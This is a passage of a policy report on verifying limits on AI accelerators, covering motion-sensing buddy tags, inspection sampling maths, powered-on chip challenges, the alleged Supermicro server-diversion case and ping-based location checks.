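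DeLand and colleagues suggest that items in transit when the inspector announces a visit be let into the site and kept apart from the rest. But their tags will have recorded movement, so the inspector can't be sure they were a routine delivery.

### Detecting a moving tag

The sensor has to detect someone moving the tag very gently but ignore vibration from a passing truck. In Sandia's 1991 design, three quartz accelerometers measured acceleration in three directions. Software converted this into an estimate of displacement and kept only the part of the signal between about 0.01 and 1 cycle per second. This removed gravity and slow temperature drift, which fall below that range, and rattling, which falls above it.

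Jordan reported that the sensor could detect an acceleration of 10 millionths of gravity. At that acceleration, a tag starting from rest would take more than two minutes to move one meter. Sandia believed that no state could move a tag so gently. The team also recorded a 60,000-pound truck crossing a speed bump four feet away and a locomotive passing at 45 miles per hour, 12 feet away. After filtering, both were clearly smaller than the signal from the very gentle movement. According to Glaser, however, Sandia apparently never built a complete tag. The sensor worked with a portable computer beside it.

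#### The 2017 prototype

Sandia and Princeton returned to the idea in a $150,000 State Department project. Their prototype had to report any movement of more than 1 meter during the notice period and could not report any of less than 0.75 meter. Either result was acceptable for distances in between. DeLand and colleagues called the limits somewhat arbitrary, since real sites might be many kilometers apart. Reviewers persuaded the team that a requirement based on acceleration would be harder to evade.

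The prototype used a commercial inertial sensor with accelerometers, gyroscopes and tilt sensors, connected to a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. The sensor could register changes of about 2 millionths of gravity. It cost $8,600, according to Glaser and colleagues, who also listed a $15 sensor 500 times less sensitive. Three lights showed the tag's status. Yellow meant the tag hadn't moved but had not yet run for the required time, such as 24 or 48 hours. Green meant it had completed that time without moving, and red meant it had moved.

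Six rechargeable cells powered the prototype for more than 24 hours, which might not cover a 48-hour notice period and fell far short of the design goal of ten years. Running continuously for ten years would take thousands of times as much energy. Jordan, who reviewed the new design, suggested that the host switch the tags on only when an inspector calls. This saves power and avoids recording anything between inspections, but the host must then switch the tags on quickly. If the host has two hours to act and another site is an hour's drive away, it can bring in extra tags before their sensors start working.

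The enclosure was a two-part aluminum box with a window for the lights and holes for a seal such as the Cobra. Inspectors could scan the metal with eddy currents to look for drilled and repaired holes. A reflective particle tag would identify the box. DeLand and colleagues wrote that the custom enclosure cost about as much as the sensor, so equipping a whole arsenal would have been expensive.

#### What the reviewers said

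Jordan and two other specialists reviewed the prototype. They warned that the whole method depended on the enclosure and the identifier, because a host that could open or copy the box would not need to fool the sensor. They recommended building the enclosure from stainless steel with fewer welds and placing the batteries where someone could change them without reaching the protected electronics.

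One comment was that rotation could hide movement from a sensor that measures only straight-line motion. A host could push the tag forward, turn it around and push it the same distance again in the original direction. The sensor would record the second push as a return, so the total would be zero. The software therefore has to use the gyroscopes as well.

Another suggestion was to replace the motion sensor with a GPS receiver, which costs less than $20 and is typically accurate to about 2.5 meters. That is too coarse for the 0.75-meter requirement, but it would easily distinguish a tag that stayed at a site from one that arrived from another site kilometers away.

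GPS signals are weak indoors, and a host that controls the building could broadcast false ones. A motion sensor avoids both problems because it needs no outside signal. A GPS receiver might still be useful as a cheap second check, especially at a data center whose location the host has already declared.

#### Princeton's cheaper tag

Glaser and Kütt (2020), in *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals*, described a simpler buddy tag with a low-noise accelerometer not subject to export controls, a small microcontroller and open-source software. They tested it indoors and outdoors. According to Princeton University, the tag contained five accelerometers, stood on a roughly coaster-sized steel plate, and cost $200 to make.

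The outdoor tests used a local commuter train because two of its cars weigh about as much as a mobile missile launcher. The tag picked up the vibration of the passing train without raising a false alarm. Glaser said the software could also detect a slight push while everything around the tag was shaking. This matters because a host might drive heavy vehicles past to hide that the tag is being moved.

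These tests make the motion sensor look practical and affordable. They are weaker evidence that it would resist cheating, because the people who designed the tag also decided how to test it. DeLand and colleagues recommended computer simulations, a live exercise and a vulnerability analysis, but no results from such an exercise or analysis appear to be public. Johnston's team defeated every seal it tested, which is a good reason to want an exercise or analysis of this kind before relying on the tag.

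### Three objections

#### Replicas

A buddy tag gives no evidence that the object it stands for is real. A host could move genuine warheads to a secret store and leave mock-ups in their place, and the number of tags would still match the number of items. The swap alone would not put the host over the limit, since the host would own as many real warheads as before. But the host could later hand over the mock-ups for dismantlement and keep the real warheads.

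DeLand and colleagues reply that the host would then have to guard and maintain the hidden warheads outside its declared system, and that finding any of them would be evidence of a violation. They also suggest sealing containers or measuring a random sample of warheads. Both remedies are sensible but bring back some of the intrusion that buddy tags were meant to avoid.

The objection is weaker for accelerators, because checking randomly chosen device keys could expose non-working replicas like those in the Supermicro case. But the check would have to happen soon after the swap, because hidden accelerators can start doing forbidden work immediately.

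#### Declarations

Another objection is that the host could simply declare how many items it has at each site. DeLand and colleagues answer that confirming one site's declaration gives no direct evidence about the total, whereas each buddy tag comes from a fixed national supply. They add that tags could work without site-by-site declarations, which some states might refuse to give.

Their second answer is stronger than their first. If a host declares the number of items at every site before the inspector chooses one, the declared numbers add up to a national total. An excess item at any declared site would make the count there exceed the declared number, just as it would leave that site short of tags. The advantage of tags is that the host can keep the numbers at other sites secret.

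Inspectors using either method will find little if inspections are rare. *Monitoring Regimes for All-Warhead Agreements* simulated a system based only on declarations, with 1,000 declared warheads and 12 inspections a year. A host that hid 20 extra warheads at declared sites had about an 85% chance of getting through the first year undetected, and one that hid 100 had about an even chance. Replacing the declarations with buddy tags would not by itself lower these chances much, because inspectors would still visit the same number of sites.

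#### The perimeter

The motion sensor stops the host from bringing in tags, but the host could still take excess items out before the inspectors arrive, so someone has to watch the perimeter during the stand-down. Jordan proposed monitors at the gates or a satellite image taken just before the announcement, which inspectors could compare with what they found.

DeLand and colleagues agree that every tagging system needs this monitoring, but their project did not cover how to do it. They also acknowledge that it is harder for warheads than for missiles, because warheads fit through smaller doors and into more rooms. Accelerators are even smaller, and satellites cannot count racks inside a building.

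### Tags for accelerators

No one appears to have published a proposal to use buddy tags for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found registries, cameras, inspections and production tracking, but their lists include no tokens of this kind. The application below is therefore extrapolated from the warhead work.

Buddy tags would suit a treaty limit much better than export controls, because they reveal excess items, whereas smuggling leaves too few. A company that bought 136,000 accelerators and secretly resold 50,000 could leave 50,000 unused tags in a storeroom that nobody inspects and distribute the rest to match its remaining chips. Every warehouse an inspector visited would look correct. Inspectors would have to count the chips at all the sites at once, or track individual chips, to find the shortage.

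The parties to a treaty would also have to choose what each tag represents. The table is for 100,000 accelerators, with eight per server or 72 per rack, at Princeton's cost of $200 per tag. A tag with a stronger enclosure would probably cost more.

| One tag per | Tags needed | Cost at $200 each | What the inspector counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 100,000 | $20 million | Accelerators inside servers | Someone must open the servers or query every chip |
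| Server | 12,500 | $2.5 million | Server chassis | Servers may hold different numbers of accelerators |
| Rack | About 1,390 | About $278,000 | Racks | Racks vary even more, and some may be partly empty |

Tags are cheap enough to put on every chip, since each would add less than 1% to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. But checking 100,000 chip tags would take far longer than checking 1,390 rack tags, and an inspector can count racks by walking down an aisle. Tagging racks makes the most sense for large data centers, as long as inspectors also check what is inside some of the racks. Tagging servers would work better for smaller sites that don't buy whole racks.

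The treaty would need an exact definition of a rack. Otherwise, a host could replace a rack of 72 accelerators with one of 144 and keep the same tag. Fetter and Garwin made a similar point about limits on soldiers, where a man with a rifle and no tag might be a police officer. The treaty would be safer if it defined a standard rack by its computing power and required additional tags for any rack with more.

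Because a tag that represents a rack isn't tied to particular chips, a technician can replace a failed accelerator without changing any tag or record. But spare accelerators on a shelf have no tags, so the treaty would have to limit their number and let inspectors count them separately. Otherwise, a host could keep hundreds of extra accelerators and call them all spares.

### The chance of choosing the right site

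Suppose a host declares 20 data centers and four of them hold more racks than tags. An inspector chooses five at random. There are C(20,5), or 15,504, ways to choose five sites from 20. Of these, C(16,5), or 4,368, miss all four sites with excess racks. The probability of choosing at least one of the four is therefore:

*1 − C(16,5)/C(20,5) = 1 − 4,368/15,504 ≈ 72%*

This is the chance of reaching such a site. It is also the chance of catching the host only if nobody removes the excess racks during the stand-down, the inspectors count correctly once inside, and the host cannot predict or influence the choice of site.

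The timing of the visits matters too. If the inspector announces the five sites together, the host has to leave all five as they are. If the inspector goes from one to the next and never returns, the host can move its excess racks to a site that has already passed. An inspector who visits sites one at a time should be willing to choose the same one again. With five independent choices and four sites in violation each time, the probability falls only slightly:

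*1 − (16/20)⁵ ≈ 67%*

A more serious problem is that buddy tags are not attached to the racks. If each of the four sites has 10 excess racks, the host can take 30 tags from one site and give 10 to each of the other three. Those three then look correct, and the fourth is 40 tags short. Without moving any racks, the host has cut the inspector's chance of choosing a site with a shortage from 72% to 25%. If the tags were attached, all four sites would still have a shortage.

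| Sites short of tags, out of 20 | Chance with 5 sites inspected | Chance with 10 sites inspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 45% | 76% |
| 4 | 72% | 96% |
| 8 | 95% | Over 99% |

An inspector should plan for the first row, since a competent cheat would concentrate the shortage at one site. Four rounds of inspection a year would raise the chance of choosing that site at least once from 25% for one round to 68%. The treaty could also restrict transfers of tags, but a state that was already hiding racks might ignore the restriction, and the tags would not record a transfer made while they were switched off.

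These figures apply only to the 20 sites on the host's list. If the host keeps every excess rack at an undeclared site, such as a rented warehouse or a military tunnel, the probability of finding one by this method is zero, even if inspectors visit all 20 declared sites. Converting 72% into an overall detection rate would require knowing how likely a cheating host is to use an undeclared site, and a host that understood the system would have a strong reason to use one.

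Glaser accepts that states could hide weapons at secret sites from the beginning, but thinks this would be risky because they might be found by intelligence agencies or by chance. Fetter and Garwin add that such a state would need a separate system for storage, maintenance and training. Hidden accelerators would also need power, cooling and staff, though a small group of racks could share a building with ordinary computers.

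The list of sites would be hard to check today, and buddy tags would not help inspectors find sites missing from it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had identified facilities housing only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although it was looking only for large facilities. They argue that if inspectors could track all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verifying AI work between rival states, also treats unknown data centers as a very important problem outside its scope.

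### A stand-down at a working data center

A stand-down of a day or two is easier for a weapons storage site than for a data center, which has customers, shift workers and deliveries. The data center's servers could keep running, though, because the rule would apply only to moving equipment. At the failure rate used earlier, a site with 100,000 accelerators would postpone only two or three replacements over 48 hours. The operator might lose more from delayed work on power supplies or cooling, so the rules would need an exception for emergencies, with an inspector or camera watching.

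Watching the exits would be harder. Guards should notice anyone wheeling out a host's 10 excess racks, but staff could take the racks apart and carry out the 720 accelerator modules in backpacks. If 100 people on each eight-hour shift carried out two modules apiece, they would finish in four shifts, or 32 hours. Inspectors would then find empty racks, which are suspicious but may not count as a violation.

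As at a chip factory, guards would have to search or X-ray bags, and staff at a commercial data center would probably object more than soldiers would. In 2017, one reviewer suggested applying the stand-down to individual storage magazines instead of the whole base. A data center could similarly close one hall and let the rest of the building work normally. The inspector would then have to assign particular tags to that hall, because otherwise the host could use tags from the rest of the building to cover a shortage there.

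Removing a running accelerator interrupts its work, so an operator could be required to check every device key when the stand-down begins and again when the inspectors arrive, and to explain any key that disappeared in between. These checks would not detect excess accelerators that the host had kept switched off or left out of the first check.

Vibration may not be a serious problem for the tags. Server fans turn many times a second, well above the frequencies that Sandia's software kept, and the tags could sit in a quiet office instead of among the racks. However, nobody appears to have tested a buddy tag in a data center.

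### Keeping movements secret

The best reason for states to consider buddy tags may be that they preserve more secrecy. Baker notes that an AI treaty might require states to disclose the locations of their data centers, but that nearly all states have accepted such disclosure for civil nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. States might therefore agree to provide a list of addresses even if they would not accept a continuous record of every accelerator's movements.

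In such a record, a sudden transfer of racks to one building might show that a company was preparing to train a large model, or that an army had taken over part of a commercial site. Frequent trips to a repair depot would suggest a high failure rate. With buddy tags, an inspector would learn how many racks were at each site visited, but not where those racks had been or how many were elsewhere.

A list of digests could provide much the same secrecy without motion sensors. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a similar system for warheads that combines American and Russian families of hash functions, the formulas that produce digests. The system is meant to prevent a host from altering its data afterwards.

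To adapt this to accelerators, the host could compute a digest for each rack every day from the rack's serial number, its site and a new random number, and send the inspector the whole list. The list can't have more entries than the treaty limit. When the inspector chooses a site, the host reveals the serial numbers and random numbers for the racks there, and the inspector recomputes their digests. Any rack without a matching entry is over the limit. The entries for other sites stay unreadable, and because the random numbers change daily, the inspector can't tell which racks have moved.

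This system would still need a stand-down, a guarded perimeter and a complete list of sites. But the host could not shift a shortage to another site after the inspector had called, and there would be no batteries to charge or enclosures to protect. Warhead custodians might prefer a physical token to a daily report on every weapon. Large data centers already keep computerized inventories, so the digests look like the better choice for accelerators.

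## Inspecting a sample on site

Buddy tags and digests help an inspector count racks, but neither shows that the racks hold working accelerators. To check that, someone has to visit the site and test the machines. Testing every machine in a large data center would take too long, so inspectors test a random sample and calculate what the result implies about the rest.

Nuclear inspectors already compare declarations with what they find on site. As Baker describes, most states must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors visit regularly to measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and maintain surveillance. The procedure below extrapolates this approach to accelerators, and its times and prices are assumptions chosen to show which steps are expensive.

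### The inspection in order

Suppose an operator declares 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, and the inspector wants to test 299 of the servers. (The formula below explains this number.)

| Step | What happens | Cost to the data center |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Inspector names the site a day ahead, but not the machines | Escorts on call all year |
| 2. Freeze | Operator stops moving equipment | Two or three accelerator replacements postponed over 48 hours |
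| 3. Inventory | Inspector compares the operator's list with the registry and repair records | A few hours of staff time, or days if the records are poor |
| 4. Draw | Both sides generate a random sample from the list | Minutes |
| 5. Location | Inspector finds each server, checks its seal and adds a temporary one | Five minutes of an escort's time per server, or 25 hours in all |
| 6. Identity test | Inspector isolates each server and challenges its chips | Half an hour per server, plus idle machines and interrupted jobs |
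| 7. Mismatches | Both sides investigate anything that failed | Staff time, and disputed servers out of use |

The freeze has to last until the identity tests are over. Otherwise, if the missing accelerators were in a secret building an hour away, the host could wait for the sample to be drawn and then bring back only the ones the inspector had chosen.

For the same reason, the operator should finalize its inventory list before the draw. It could send the inspector a digest of the list as soon as it receives notice, then hand over the list when the inspector arrives. The inspector should resolve any discrepancies between the list and the registry before the draw, because a host could later explain a missing server as a clerical error.

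The inspector can also check whether the site has enough electricity to run the accelerators it claims to hold. At roughly one kilowatt each, 100,000 busy accelerators would use about 100 megawatts. Electricity bills are useful evidence because a separate company issues them, though a state that owned the power company could falsify them too.

Neither side should control which machines are selected, because the inspector might target a particular customer's machines and the host would steer the selection away from machines that would fail inspection. To prevent both, the inspector writes down a secret number and gives the host a cryptographic hash of it. The host then announces a second number, the inspector reveals the first, and an agreed program uses both numbers to choose entries from the list. An inspector with a specific suspicion could be allowed to add a few machines, but should not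 count them as part of the random sample.

Checking a sample of servers from the list can reveal missing servers but not unlisted ones. To look for unlisted servers, the inspector should also pick random spots on the floor and check that whatever is there appears on the list.

#### The cost of interrupted work

The identity test is the expensive step. A large training run uses thousands of accelerators, and removing one server may halt all of them until the operator restarts the run from its last saved state. If each removal idles 10,000 accelerators for 15 minutes, and an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, removing 299 servers one at a time would cost about $2.2 million.

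Removing all 299 servers together would be much cheaper. Ten teams of inspectors could test them in about 15 hours. The idle servers would cost about $108,000 in lost rent, and restarting ten large runs would cost another $75,000. The total is about 2.5% of what the whole site would earn in a day. The temporary seals would show whether anyone had opened a server while it waited for its test.

Baker reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. His rough calculations put the direct cost of inspections, including interruptions, below or close to what states have accepted for nuclear nonproliferation, if the rules cover only computing-intensive AI development in data centers.

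### How many machines to test

Let *N* be the number of items on the list and *M* the number that are missing or replaced. Let *q* be the chance that the test exposes a bad item when the inspector picks one. A single random check therefore exposes a bad item with probability *qM/N*. If the checks are independent, the chance that *n* of them all miss is:

*(1 − qM/N)ⁿ*

The inspector wants at least one success with probability *p*, so the chance of missing every time should be 1 − *p*:

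*(1 − qM/N)ⁿ = 1 − p*

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the sample size, which the inspector rounds up:

*n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − qM/N)*

If 1,000 of 100,000 accelerators are bad, an inspector with a perfect test needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or 299 checks, for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the test detects only one bad item in ten, the inspector needs 2,995 checks. The table gives the sample size for other cases, all with *N* = 100,000 and *p* = 95%.

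| Bad items | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 100 | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

If *q* = 0, the formula has no solution, because the denominator, ln(1), is zero. An inspector who reads serial numbers could check all 100,000 machines and still miss every replica that carried a genuine label.

The formula assumes the inspector could pick the same item twice, so it errs on the safe side by overstating the number of checks needed. Ruling out repeats only reduces the number from 299 to 298 at a large site, but it matters more at a small one. With 10 replicas among 100 servers, the formula gives 29 checks when 25 are enough.

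Counting accelerators that share a server as separate checks would be a more serious mistake. An inspector might test all eight accelerators in each of 38 servers and report 304 checks. But if the host replaced whole servers, 1,000 missing accelerators would mean 125 replaced servers out of 12,500, or 1%. Testing 38 servers gives only a 32% chance of finding at least one of them. The inspector needs to test 299 servers, which is why the example above uses that number.

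Testing all eight accelerators in each chosen server is still worthwhile, since most of the cost comes from taking the server out of use. If a thief had removed one accelerator from each of 1,000 servers, 8% of the servers would be affected, and fully testing 36 servers would be enough.

#### Choosing M

The parties have to decide how large a violation they want to catch. In Baker's scheme, which tracks the chips themselves, *M* would be the number of accelerators that had left their declared locations or that someone had tampered with. If one list covered all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, detecting a violation involving 10,000 of them, his lower limit for a serious violation, would take about 5,990 checks with a perfect test. The sample size depends on the proportion of bad chips, so a longer list does not need a larger sample if the number of bad chips grows in proportion.

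The formula also fits a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Baker calls closely related to his own. Under Shavit's proposal, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check what the chips had been used for. *M* would then be the number of chips that took part in a forbidden training run, even if all of them were in their declared places. A chip might have saved no snapshot during the run, so *q* would be less than 1.

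Neither version helps with chips that nobody declared. An earlier nuclear inspection system had the same weakness. It concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, although they faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

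### Challenging a chip with the power on

The value of *q* depends on the test and on how the host cheats. To make it as high as possible, the inspector should challenge the chip's device key while the server is cut off from everything else:

1. The operator moves customers' work off the server and clears its memory, so that the inspector's equipment has nothing to copy.
2. The inspector unplugs every network cable, including the separate one for remote management, and looks for radios and unexplained parts.
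3. The inspector connects a small tester that both sides have examined. It sends a new random number to each accelerator.
4. Each accelerator signs its number. The tester checks the signatures against the certificates and the server's signed parts list.
5. The tester sets a calculation that depends on another random number and that only a working accelerator of the declared model could finish in time.
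6. The operator restarts the server with its own software and puts it back into service.

Step 5 guards against a stolen key, because a cheap computer with a copy of the key could not match an accelerator's speed. No one appears to have published a trial of the full sequence at a data center, though the signing uses features that leading accelerators already have.

The isolation in step 2 is meant to prevent a relay, in which a small computer inside a replica forwards the random number to the real chip, perhaps in another country, and sends back the chip's reply. If the real chip were idle, it could also do the calculation.

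An inspector can partly guard against relayed challenges by timing the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so relaying a challenge to a chip 2,000 kilometers away adds at least 20 milliseconds to the round trip. But the time a chip takes to sign varies. If it varies by 5 milliseconds, the inspector cannot rule out a chip up to 500 kilometers away. Isolation prevents relaying at any distance, as long as the inspector finds every connection.

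The next table gives a judgment of which tests would expose which kinds of cheating.

| Test | Empty space | Non-working replica | Replica that relays replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | Yes | No | No |
| Switch the server on | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Challenge over the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timed challenge | Yes | Yes | If the real chip is far enough away |
| Challenge in isolation | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a hidden link remains |

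Most tests catch a given kind of cheating either nearly every time or almost never, so an average value of *q* can be misleading. A test that catches every crude replica but no relaying replica might average 0.5 across the two, but its *q* against a host that uses relays is zero, and repeating it thousands of times would not help. The inspector should therefore calculate the sample size using the *q* for the kind of cheating that the test is worst at catching.

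Servers in storage are harder to test. An eight-accelerator server can draw more than 8 kilowatts, which is more than an ordinary wall socket supplies, and some models also need liquid cooling. The inspector could have the warehouse install a test bench, or could seal the chosen servers and have them taken to a data center. Either would probably take a few hours per server. Remote checks cost far less, but they don't work on servers that are boxed up.

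### Resolving mismatches

Each kind of test failure has at least one innocent explanation, so the inspector should ask for evidence that would confirm that explanation before treating the failure as a violation.

| Result | Possible innocent explanation | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Server is not in its place | Staff moved it before the freeze | Movement record, then a test where it is now |
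| Chip does not reply | Chip has failed | Fault log, and a match between the board and its reference picture |
| A different key replies | Technician replaced the chip | Signed repair record, and the old chip or proof of its destruction |
| Right key, slow calculation | Overheating or a partial fault | Second test after cooling |
| Right key, late reply | Software delay | Second test in isolation |

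Inspectors will find some mismatches on almost every visit. At the replacement rate used earlier, 0.45% a year, if they tested one accelerator in each of 299 servers one year after the last update, they would find one or two legitimate replacements. If they tested all eight accelerators in each server, they would find about 11. If the repair records are good, each mismatch should take only minutes to explain.

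The host should have a short deadline for finding a missing server, and the freeze should continue during the search. A server that reappears the next morning may have come from a storeroom down the hall or from an undeclared site. A camera or the inspector's own guard at the exits can help determine which.

The sample of 299 assumes that the inspector will raise the alarm after finding a single loss that nobody can explain. If the inspector acts only after finding two, the sample has to grow to 473 to keep the same 95% chance of raising the alarm. The parties should agree on the number before the first inspection, because the host will always want to excuse the first loss.

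### The Supermicro-linked case

The Supermicro case is the best-documented attempt to defeat inspections of AI servers. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's cofounder; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they called a "fixer". The account below comes from the prosecutors. Liaw denies the charges, and the case has not gone to trial.

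According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors gave a figure for the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say it reached at least $510 million worth of servers.

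As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, an account of the indictment, reports that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data center space for its servers.

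The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas, including for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. According to the indictment, as quoted by the California broadcaster KION, one auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment" at the buyer's expense while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the replicas.

In December 2025, the Commerce Department sent an officer to check that the servers were where the exporter had declared. Before the visit, prosecutors say, Sun and a broker unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to loosen and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, and put the replicas back in the manufacturer's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. Sun also allegedly lied to the officer during the inspection.

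#### The case in December 2026

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. His plea is strong evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it does not establish every detail in the indictment or prove the case against anyone else.

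Liaw's trial is due to start in March 2027. Supermicro is not a defendant. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that an investigation led by the company's board found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme.

On December 8, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They allege that he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose chips Nvidia had trouble finding in 2025, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. Shao and Chang are both fugitives, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026). *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) also alleges that the group diverted servers partly for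 Megaspeed and its customers.

### Controls that should have exposed the scheme

If the indictment is accurate, the inspections relied on evidence that the people being inspected could prepare in advance. The table lists each alleged trick with a control that should have exposed it.

| Alleged trick | Control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moving labels and serial numbers | An identifier that nobody can move intact, such as a device key or particle tag | Someone must enroll it at the factory |
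| Staging replicas before a visit | Short notice | Replicas may already be in place |
| Controlling the auditors' access | A random sample drawn on site, with a right to reach every item in it | Host may claim that safety or customer secrecy prevents access |
| Non-working replicas | Powered-on identity challenge | Relays, unless the inspector isolates the server |
| A "friendly" auditor and photographs | Inspectors whom the seller and buyer do not choose, and signed replies sent to headquarters | Bribery |
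| False leases | A visit to the data center, and electricity records | Buyer may rent real space and leave it empty |

The powered-on challenge would probably have made the biggest difference. The alleged replicas did not work, so switching them on would have exposed them. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, testing five at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. The inspector would have needed a suitable power supply, but not a large team.

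Even a day's notice would have left enough time to prepare the warehouses. Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland* describes messages in which executives allegedly discussed bringing in 100 people, including forklift operators, with meals and a shuttle bus. Working in pairs, 100 people could prepare 1,000 replicas in about seven hours if each pair took 20 minutes to unpack, relabel and repack one.

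Advance notice would matter more if the inspector withheld the list of serial numbers until arrival. The smugglers reused replicas from August, which suggests that they did not keep a separate, correctly labeled replica for every missing server. They would have needed one for each server if they had no time to move the stickers. This would have raised their costs, though plastic and sheet metal are cheap compared with a real server.

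An earlier review of Supermicro's exports shows how little a small sample of documents can establish. In 2024, when the alleged scheme was already under way, a board member examined 11 transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's former auditor had picked out those transactions, so they were not a random sample. Even 11 random checks with a perfect test would have had only about a 10% chance of finding a problem that affected 1% of transactions. If the sellers and the buyer had both falsified the paperwork, *q* might have been close to zero.

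A dishonest inspector is the hardest problem on the list. Headquarters could send the random numbers directly to the tester and check the signed replies itself, so that an inspector could not approve a dead server without visiting the site. But headquarters cannot see whether the inspector unplugged the network cables. A corrupt inspector could leave one connected and let a replica relay the challenge to China. Sending two inspectors with different employers, chosen only shortly before the visit, would mean that a smuggler had to bribe both at short notice.

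## Checking location from a distance

Unlike a warhead, a running accelerator can respond to messages from another city, so its location can be checked without sending an inspector. If the chip has a device key, headquarters can send it a challenge every day, and the delay before the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Ping-based location verification works this way.

### From reply time to distance

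A check would run as follows:

1. The verifier sets up trusted servers at known addresses, ideally close to the data centers it wants to check.
2. A server sends the chip a new random number to sign, as in an on-site test, and starts a clock.
3. When the signed reply arrives, the server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. It repeats the test many times and keeps the shortest time, because traffic on the network slows some replies.
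5. Other servers do the same. The chip must be inside all of their circles, and the verifier compares that area with the address in the registry.

The signal has to cover the distance *d* twice. If *c* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time, then:

*d ≤ ct/2*

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within:

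*200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km*

Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so one fast reply is good evidence that the chip is close. A slow reply may just mean that the network is busy.

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, faster than signals in fiber, so a host with a chain of microwave towers could be up to 1,500 kilometers away and still reply in 10 milliseconds. A verifier should use the higher speed when the host is a government.

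### Detours and processing time

Each extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometers to the fiber bound. The table uses illustrative delays to show how a chip only 300 kilometers from a server could take 10 milliseconds to reply.

| Cause | Time added | Distance added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trip of 300 km each way | 3 ms | 300 km |
| Cable route that is 200 km longer | 2 ms | 200 km |
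| Routers and congestion | 1 ms | 100 km |
| Chip computes its signature | 4 ms | 400 km |
| Total | 10 ms | 1,000 km |

If the verifier knew that every genuine chip needed at least 4 milliseconds to sign, it could subtract that time and shrink the bound to 600 kilometers. But a host that found a way to sign in 1 millisecond could then be 300 kilometers farther away than the verifier believed.

Cryptographers have a better solution, called distance bounding. The chip first commits to a secret number. During the timed exchange, it only has to combine that number with the server's, which is very quick. It signs a record of the exchange afterwards, so the slow calculation isn't timed. This works only if the secret number stays inside the chip until the timing is over, since otherwise a computer near the server could answer for the chip.

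The verifier can also get a tighter but less secure estimate by measuring how fast internet traffic normally travels in a region and calculating the distance from that speed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a cheat could reply faster than expected by using dark fiber, which is private cable with no other traffic on it. Suppose traffic normally covers 120,000 kilometers per second. The verifier would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is 600 kilometers away, but a chip on dark fiber could be 1,000 kilometers away.

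### Countries are easier than buildings

IAPS distinguishes finding a chip anywhere from checking that it is not in a restricted country, which can be much easier. For example, a data center in Johor, Malaysia, is just across the strait from Singapore but roughly 2,000 kilometers from the Chinese island of Hainan. If a chip there replies to a Singapore server within 5 milliseconds, it can be at most 500 kilometers away by fiber, or 750 kilometers by radio. It is therefore not in China, though it could be in a different warehouse in Malaysia or Indonesia.

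Location would be harder to verify in northern Vietnam. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there would need to reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. That would be impossible however short the cable, because generating the signature alone would take 4 milliseconds (see table).

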